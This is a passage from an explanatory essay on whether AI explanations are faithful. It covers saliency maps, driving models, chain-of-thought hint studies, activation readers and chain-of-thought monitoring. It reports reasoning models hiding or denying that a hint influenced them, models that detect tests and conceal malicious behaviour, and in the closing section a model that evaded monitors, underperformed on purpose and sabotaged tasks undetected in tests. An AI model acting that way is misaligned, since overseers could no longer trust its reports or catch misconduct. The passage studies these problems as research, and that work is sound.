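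They tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys the bricks from above. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it.

If that is right, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them move objects directly, which avoids the smudged images that editing pixels produces. In one test they mirrored the bricks, which put the tunnel on the other side, and in another they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel in either test, so the presence of a tunnel alone does not explain why that patch of the screen was important to the agent.

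The agent may still sometimes aim at tunnels, because the test tracked the highlighting and not where the ball went. It might have learned to use tunnels only on the side where they usually appeared in training, but that rule would still differ from the one people read into the map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then state precisely and test by changing the game.

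A captioning network could make the original mistake harder to notice. It would be trained on people's commentary and aligned with the agent's highlighted regions, so it would probably produce "I am aiming at the tunnel", which would match both the map and what viewers expect.

### Explaining a car that learned from reward

In *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023) explained the actions of a car trained by reward in a simulated town. The car lost 200 points for a collision or for leaving the road, gained 100 for reaching its destination, and earned points during the drive for moving quickly along its lane. A separate network then received a picture from the drive with a question such as "Why is the car turning to the left?" and chose an answer from about 1,000 candidates.

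The researchers trained the answering network on 250 pictures, 50 for each of five actions, and tested it on 100 more. It answered 80 correctly. All 20 mistakes were on ordinary left turns, which it mostly treated as right turns.

The score is less impressive than it sounds, because each question names the action and each action has exactly one correct answer. A left turn, for example, always happens "because the road is bending to the left". A list of the five questions and their answers would have scored 100 out of 100 without any pictures.

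Even a perfect score would not have shown why the car turned. The car turned left because a planning program had already set a route that went left, and training rewarded the car for following it. The approved answer at junctions is instead that there is no obstacle on the other side and the car can turn safely, although the car met no moving traffic. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that they built the explanations independently of the agent's decisions, and they warn that such explanations may not reflect how the agent decides. Training the agent by reward makes no difference to the explanation if the system that produces it has no access to the agent.

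### Letting the description decide

A designer can also reverse the order, so that a network describes the scene first and the description then determines the action. Dong, Chen and Labi (2023) built such a system at Purdue University, described in *Promoting CAV Deployment by Enhancing the Perception Phase of Autonomous Driving*. A captioning network turns a road picture into a list of reasons, such as "solid line on the left; obstacles on the right lane". A short set of rules is then applied to keywords in the list. The car may not turn left if the list includes an obstacle, a solid line or no lane on the left, and similar rules apply to the right.

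On 4,985 test pictures, the system's F1 score was 0.66 for reasons and 0.93 for actions. A conventional network that predicted both directly scored 0.65 and 0.83. Actions are easier to get right because one correct reason is enough. If two things rule out a right turn and the network independently detects each with a probability of two thirds, it misses both one time in nine, so it forbids the turn 89% of the time, often with an incomplete explanation.

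When the network misses the only relevant reason, the action is wrong too. One picture had a solid line on each side and an obstacle on the right. The network listed the two reasons against turning right but left out the line on the left, so the rulebook didn't forbid a left turn.

Such an explanation is faithful by construction for the last step. The rulebook's only input is the words, so deleting "solid line on the left" can change the decision. This is a much stronger guarantee than aligned attention gives. Jain and Wallace mention a similar idea for text, in which a network selects a few words and bases its verdict only on those.

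The guarantee doesn't cover the step from the picture to the words. Suppose the lift robot's network writes "an urgent patient is waiting" whenever it detects a red jacket, and a rule makes the robot yield if that sentence appears. The robot yields because of the sentence, but the network wrote the sentence because of the jacket, so the decision still depends on a proxy cue, now through the description.

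That is still progress, because a mistake in the description is easier to catch. If the robot boards in front of an unescorted patient, it will record that nobody urgent was waiting, and anyone with the photograph can see that this is false. A captioning network that justifies decisions afterwards might make the same mistake, but correcting it would not change the robot's behaviour. Here, training the network to describe patients correctly also improves the decisions.

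The drawback is that the decision can use only what the words express. Dong and colleagues found that their network mentioned obstacles too far away to matter, because the word "obstacle" doesn't indicate distance, and that this could make the car overcautious. They propose adding distances to the training sentences. For moral decisions, someone would also have to write the rulebook, which brings back the conflicts and gaps that led designers to try learning.

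In the attention maps, when the network produced words about the left, its attention often fell on the right as well. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned that left and right are relative. That may be so, but Atrey and colleagues want researchers to test such claims by changing the scene.

### Driving models that reason in words

Newer driving systems often combine vision, language and control in one large model. Such a model takes in camera images, writes brief reasoning, and then outputs a *trajectory*, the path it plans to follow. Unlike the Purdue system, which also produces its description first, these models have no rulebook that forces the trajectory to depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some of them produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, so the text can be coherent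 and still have no effect on the driving.

Researchers can check this by replacing the text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, calling for emergency braking in one case and for a turn or hard acceleration in others. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had the camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, under any conditions. It slightly influenced a second model, OpenREAD, but only without the images.

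Another test of Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that when VLADriveBench, a benchmark run in a driving simulator, was also used to intervene on the reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, but that of another model, ORION, did not. Both teams changed the reasoning text rather than only checking whether it seemed to match the driving. The results may differ because of the scenes, the replacement texts or how large a change counts as an effect. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, it is too early to conclude whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving.

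Text could be true even if it has no influence on the trajectory. Kim's explainer never influenced its controller, but if a red light causes both the braking and the sentence about the light, the sentence names the right cue. To find out whether the text names the right cue, researchers have to change the scene as well as the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method that does both. It changes the meaning of the reasoning to see how the trajectory responds, and it removes an object that the reasoning picked out and has the model produce new reasoning and a new trajectory.

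Developers can also try to train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving model trained with a reward that had three equally weighted parts: how closely its trajectory matched an expert's, whether its reasoning had the required structure, and a faithfulness score from a critic called Pinocchio. The faithfulness score addresses the omission in the bird captioner's reward, but the result then depends on the critic. In the lift example, urgent patients and red jackets always appear together in ordinary scenes, so a critic that had learned only from those scenes could not tell which of the two an honest explanation should name.

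## Language models as explainers of decisions

A general-purpose language model can make a decision and explain it in the same piece of text, so it doesn't need a separate captioning network. If the hospital described each scene at the lift in words and asked such a model what the robot should do, the model might answer "Yield, because the man on the trolley needs surgery." The same weights produce the decision and the explanation, so the explanation seems more likely to be true than one from the bird captioner. But people also explain their choices with the same brain that made them, and the choice blindness experiments showed that their explanations can still be false.

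Researchers have also updated the two-network design so that a second language model takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English.

### Reasons from the model that decides

A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If a user asks the model to reason step by step before answering, the written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, becomes part of the input for the answer. Developers use reward training to build *reasoning models*, which produce a chain of thought before every answer without being asked.

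Reasons can affect a decision only if they come before it. But the question is part of the input too, so the answer can depend on something in the question that the chain of thought never mentions. Miles Turpin and colleagues examined this problem in 2023 in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think". *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the early experiments added text to a question to suggest a particular answer. The added text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

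"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reasoning models accurately report how they reach their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases where such models denied seeing a hint in a question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often this happens in 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The models produce a chain of thought and a final answer, and most users read only the answer.

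| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both parts | 32.3% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither part | 11.8% |

(The figure for both parts is what remains after subtracting the others.) Someone who read only the final answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read everything. The gap was largest for certain models when they were given hints the study labels "unethical" or "consistency". In some of these combinations of model and hint, the model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in more than 90% of cases.

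A model can also mention a hint without reporting its influence. For example, it could note the hint, dismiss it, cite another reason and still give the hinted answer. The 88% is therefore an upper limit on how often the text reported the hint's influence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This view has some merit, since the reasons an explanation gives may have affected the answer even if it leaves out one cue. If the reasoning narrows five answers to two and the hint determines which of them the model gives, most of the explanation is true. But an incomplete explanation can still fail the person who needs it, like the lender's notice that left out the applicant's heavy borrowing.

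### Moral reasons before and after the verdict

Most moral dilemmas have no established correct answer, so researchers can't plant a hint that points to a wrong one. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the reasons models give before a moral verdict with those they give after one.

They wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which can save only one of two groups. Each group had one to five members, whose gender, age, social status and fitness varied across the dilemmas. In one condition, a model had to reason step by step before deciding, and in the other it had to decide before giving its reasoning.

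After reading about 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, including saving the most lives and saving those who will contribute most in the future. They classed the other eight as deontological, including treating everyone equally and protecting the vulnerable. Another language model then sorted the reasons in each response. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.82, so it made some mistakes.

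| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of the reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A score of 1 means a model always saves the larger group. The shares are calculated from the paper's measure, the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, which was 0.052 and 0.230. Samway and colleagues summarise the reasoning before verdicts as mostly deontological, but by their averages it was close to an even split. Deontological reasons were in the majority only for dilemmas about gender and social status.

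In the table, models that decided first saved the larger group less often but appealed to consequences more. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to decide at once relies on associations from its training, such as those between a group of people and how much they matter, and then builds a consequentialist case for its decision. If so, the explanations given after the decision are justifications in the sense used for the bird captioner.

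However, the order also changed the decisions, so the experiment does not compare two explanations of the same decision. Suppose a model saves one doctor when it decides first and five criminals when it reasons first. In the first case it will naturally cite the doctor's future patients, which counts as a consequentialist reason. In the second it may cite the equal value of every life, which counts as a deontological one. Some of the difference in reasons could therefore come from the difference in verdicts. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model reached the same verdict both times would help to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict.

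Samway and colleagues also compared models with one another, and found that the reasons a model gave before its verdicts predicted how often it saved the larger group much better than the reasons it gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that a chain of thought is more faithful than a later explanation, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. Reasoning first could make a model's stated reasons agree with its choices even if those reasons leave out some of the cues that mattered.

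To test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its choice, researchers have to change only one detail of a dilemma at a time. Suppose a model faces 100 choices between one man and one woman, saves the woman in 90 of them, and always explains that all lives have equal value. Equal value can't be the reason it chose the woman, because it applies to both people. A researcher can then swap the order of the options. If the model still mostly saves the woman, gender made the difference and the explanation left it out. If the model instead saves whoever is listed first, the explanation left out the effect of the order, which is morally irrelevant.

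Dilemmas about gender also drew the highest share of deontological reasons in the study. Samway and colleagues suggest that this is because discussions of gender emphasise fairness and non-discrimination. Models may therefore be most likely to talk about fairness in the cases where an unmentioned preference would be most objectionable. A hospital that used a language model at the lift would have good reason to test for such preferences, whatever explanations the model gave.

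### Training a model to report what counts

In the tests with hints, researchers check whether a model mentions a cue unprompted. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead asked models how much each cue affected their decisions, and tried to train them to answer more accurately.

They invented 100 shoppers, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, is choosing between flats that differ in five attributes, including ceiling height and size. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the shopper picks the option with the higher total

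w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅,

where each o measures how much of an attribute the option has. If ceiling height has a weight of 80 and natural light has a weight of −40, a flat that scores 0.7 and 0.5 on these two gets 56 − 20 = 36. One that scores 0.2 and 0.9 gets 16 − 36 = −20, so Macbeth takes the first, other things being equal.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without stating the weights. They then gave the models new choices and used statistics to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. The table shows the correlation between the reported and learned weights, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly and about 0 if the models were guessing.

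| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the middle row. The researchers used 50 of the shoppers for the further training and tested the models on the other 50. This training also improved the models' reports about choices they hadn't been trained to make, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

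This is encouraging, because a model that could give the weights of "patient" and "red jackets" would answer the hospital's question directly. But a correlation of 0.74 means that the reports account for only about 55% of the variation in the weights (0.74 squared), so serious errors are still possible. The choices were also the kind a shopper makes, with five labelled attributes. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and they note that learning to choose in a certain way may have produced the matching reports as a side effect.

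To check the reports, the hospital would again need edited scenes in which the attributes vary separately. With enough of these scenes, it could work out the weights from the model's choices, without asking the model. Trained self-report is therefore most useful for decisions nobody has tested, where its accuracy depends on how well the training carries over.

### A second network that reads the first

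A model's own report is only more output from the same model, so researchers who want to find out what the model has computed can give its activations to a second network. The captioning networks for birds and cars also took in activations from the decision network, but they learned their sentences from people who had seen only the picture or the road. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model on questions and answers about the activations themselves.

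To train the reader, the researchers needed activations whose content they already knew, so they planted it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes using a "control prompt" to put a chosen attribute into the model that the reader will examine, for instance by telling it to talk like a pirate. Another language model writes the control prompts and suitable questions and answers, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" For some training examples, the reader receives activations only from the conversation after the control prompt, so that it can't just copy the instruction.

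Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples in total. Besides questions about control prompts, the readers answered yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive. They also predicted the words before or after those the activations came from. This last task needs no human labels, so it can supply unlimited training data.

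The question to the reader contains placeholders, and the researchers add an activation from the other model at each one. If h is the reader's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be read, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With two numbers instead of thousands, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let v be (0, 2). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). The scaling ensures that activations of any size have a similar effect on the reader.

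Karvonen and colleagues tested their reader on models with planted secrets. Twenty models had learned to give clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for interpreting activations. Another model followed hidden instructions written in a code, and the reader was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The reader also beat the earlier tools at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its users. On two of these three tests, it did at least as well as the best method that used only conversation.

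In another test, the researchers gave the reader a model's activations after extra training minus its activations before. One model had trained on risky financial advice. Although the prompt was innocuous, the reader's descriptions helped an auditor identify that subject about as well as an existing technique that needed separate tuning for each task.

These results show that a network can turn activations into true statements that its training never included, but one reader was wrong about the secret word almost four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their readers often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. Planted secrets may also be easier to find than the causes of ordinary behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* found for three other interpretation tools.

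### When the reader guesses from context

A reader can answer correctly without extracting any information about the decision network. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers, such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA-style reader with an ordinary copy of the same language model, which received the original text instead of the activations. Both were right 64% of the time on average with one model, while with another the reader was right 61% of the time and the copy 68%.

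Li and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and gave only that reconstruction to an ordinary model, which again answered correctly about 64% of the time on average. A reader could therefore do well on these questions by reconstructing the text and answering from general knowledge. In further experiments, a reader that had knowledge the examined model lacked tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

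The bird captioner's problem could also arise at the lift. If a model responded only to red jackets, a reader could still reconstruct the whole scene from its activations and give the patient as the reason for yielding, because that is why people would yield. The reader's answer would draw on the activations, but it would justify the decision without identifying what caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this objection with a test designed by Li and colleagues. They taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and gave the reader activations from a sentence that contained only the person's name, so reconstructing the sentence wouldn't reveal the fact. For three openly available models, the readers were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. The readers evidently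 recover some facts that the text doesn't contain, but the openly available models themselves were right over 80% of the time when asked open questions.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame much of the guessing on the training questions. Training a reader on questions whose answers aren't in the activations rewards it for guessing. They replaced the LatentQA questions with ones based on real chains of thought. A language model cut each chain in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the answer had to be plausibly present in the first part's activations.

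This was the most effective of their four changes. The others were to use activations from several layers, train on text the examined model had produced, and add the activations more strongly. Together, the four changes raised the score on the team's own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains in capability as marginal and report that the readers still frequently invent things.

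They also found that some readers know more than their answers suggest. (One reader answered "no" to almost every question about whether a model was flattering its user, so it was right only half the time. But it leaned more towards "yes" when the model really was flattering. Given one case of each kind, this lean would have picked out the right one 83% of the time.)

Another remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time in a version that used one activation. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This suits an auditor who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. However, repetition helps against random guesses but not consistent errors, so a reader that always infers a patient from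 a trolley would pass this check even when the inference is wrong.

### Words the model is ready to produce

A tool without a second language model can't fill gaps with that model's general knowledge. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation h would alter the model's final layer, at the current position in the text or a later one, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

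J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result to the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. On average, the activation makes the model more likely to produce these words at some point, though it may not produce them this time.

When a model was reading suspicious search results, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged them as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward networks, much like the one in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, the words the lens found included "reward" and "bias". In some safety tests, they included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the models had detected the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation patterns for these words, the models could show malicious behaviour that they had not otherwise shown.

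Saliency maps and plausible captions lack that last step. Without it, a list containing "patient" and "urgent" would be only a hypothesis about why a model yielded. The lens also covers only single words, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an imperfect tool.

Their wider finding implies a limit on what any self-report can achieve. The patterns a model can put into words are a small part of what it computes. When that part is suppressed, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. If red jackets influence a decision through the larger, automatic part, the model may be unable to mention them, however well its developers have trained it to report its reasons.

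### Whether rewarding explanations makes them truer

How training changes explanations depends on what the reward compares them with. For example, if nurses rate "because of the patient" 1 and "because of the red jackets" 0.2, their ratings could teach the red-jacket robot's captioning network to give the first explanation, even though it is false.

The hospital could check a share q of the explanations by editing the photographs, and replace the nurses' rating with 1 if the explanation passes and −1 if it fails. The false explanation then earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, and the true one earns 0.2(1 − q) + q = 0.2 + 0.8q. The true explanation earns more when

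0.2 + 0.8q > 1 − 2q, that is, when q > 0.29.

With a reward of −5 for failing a check, checking only 12% of explanations would be enough to outweigh the nurses' preferences, provided the captioning network can't tell which explanations the hospital will check. If the hospital checks only scenes on one ward, the network could learn to give true explanations there and merely convincing ones elsewhere. Such gains can be narrow. Hase and Potts's training improved explanations much more for planted hints than for general questions.

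Plunkett and colleagues could train for accuracy because they had chosen the weights. *Natural language autoencoders* are a way to train explanations when nobody knows the right answer. In Anthropic's description, one copy of Claude turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. An explanation scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Reward training adjusts both copies together, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The explanations read as plausible and became more informative during training, although the reward was for reconstruction.

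This reward doesn't depend on what people want to hear, which is an advantage over ratings. But it favours a full description of what the activation contains, which can include cues the decision didn't use. For example, mentioning the trolley could help the second copy even if the model would have yielded without it.

Training on explanations can also change the decisions. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train its conduct directly, but it behaved measurably better when nobody interrupted it. After this training, the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest" in those uninterrupted situations, and removing the corresponding patterns largely undid the improvement. An explanation that cites honesty may therefore become more accurate because training made the model more honest, not because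 the model became better at reporting its reasons.

This welcome result doesn't justify trusting every well-phrased principle. A model could learn to recite principles without acting on them, and the only evidence against that here comes from the tests of uninterrupted behaviour and the removal of patterns. Samway and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference training illustrates why a model's stated reasons and its choices need to be measured separately. After training, the reasons became more deontological in three of the four models, and the researchers report that all four saved the larger group more often. The two changes are compatible, since someone who counts every life equally has a reason to save five people rather than one, but neither could have been inferred from the other.

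Plunkett and colleagues write that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning, or chains of thought, because this could encourage deception. If a monitor penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

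Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for misconduct, usually with another model that reads it and flags problems. *Monitorability* is how well such a monitor can detect what the model is doing. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Their caution looks justified after the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths. The news site Forkast reports that control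 over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The company stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

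OpenAI's claims that the model behaves better and that it is harder to monitor could both be true. But if it is harder to monitor, evidence that it behaves better is also harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the fall could have happened because the text revealed less, rather than because the model behaved better. Tests that measure only actions, such as whether the model deleted a file it had no permission to touch, don't have this weakness.

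OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Activation readers are an obvious candidate, and Bauer and colleagues expect them to be especially valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. They point out that when a model does write down its reasoning, an auditor can often learn as much by reading the chain of thought. Their improved readers were for Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, fewer than the language model behind Delphi had in 2021.
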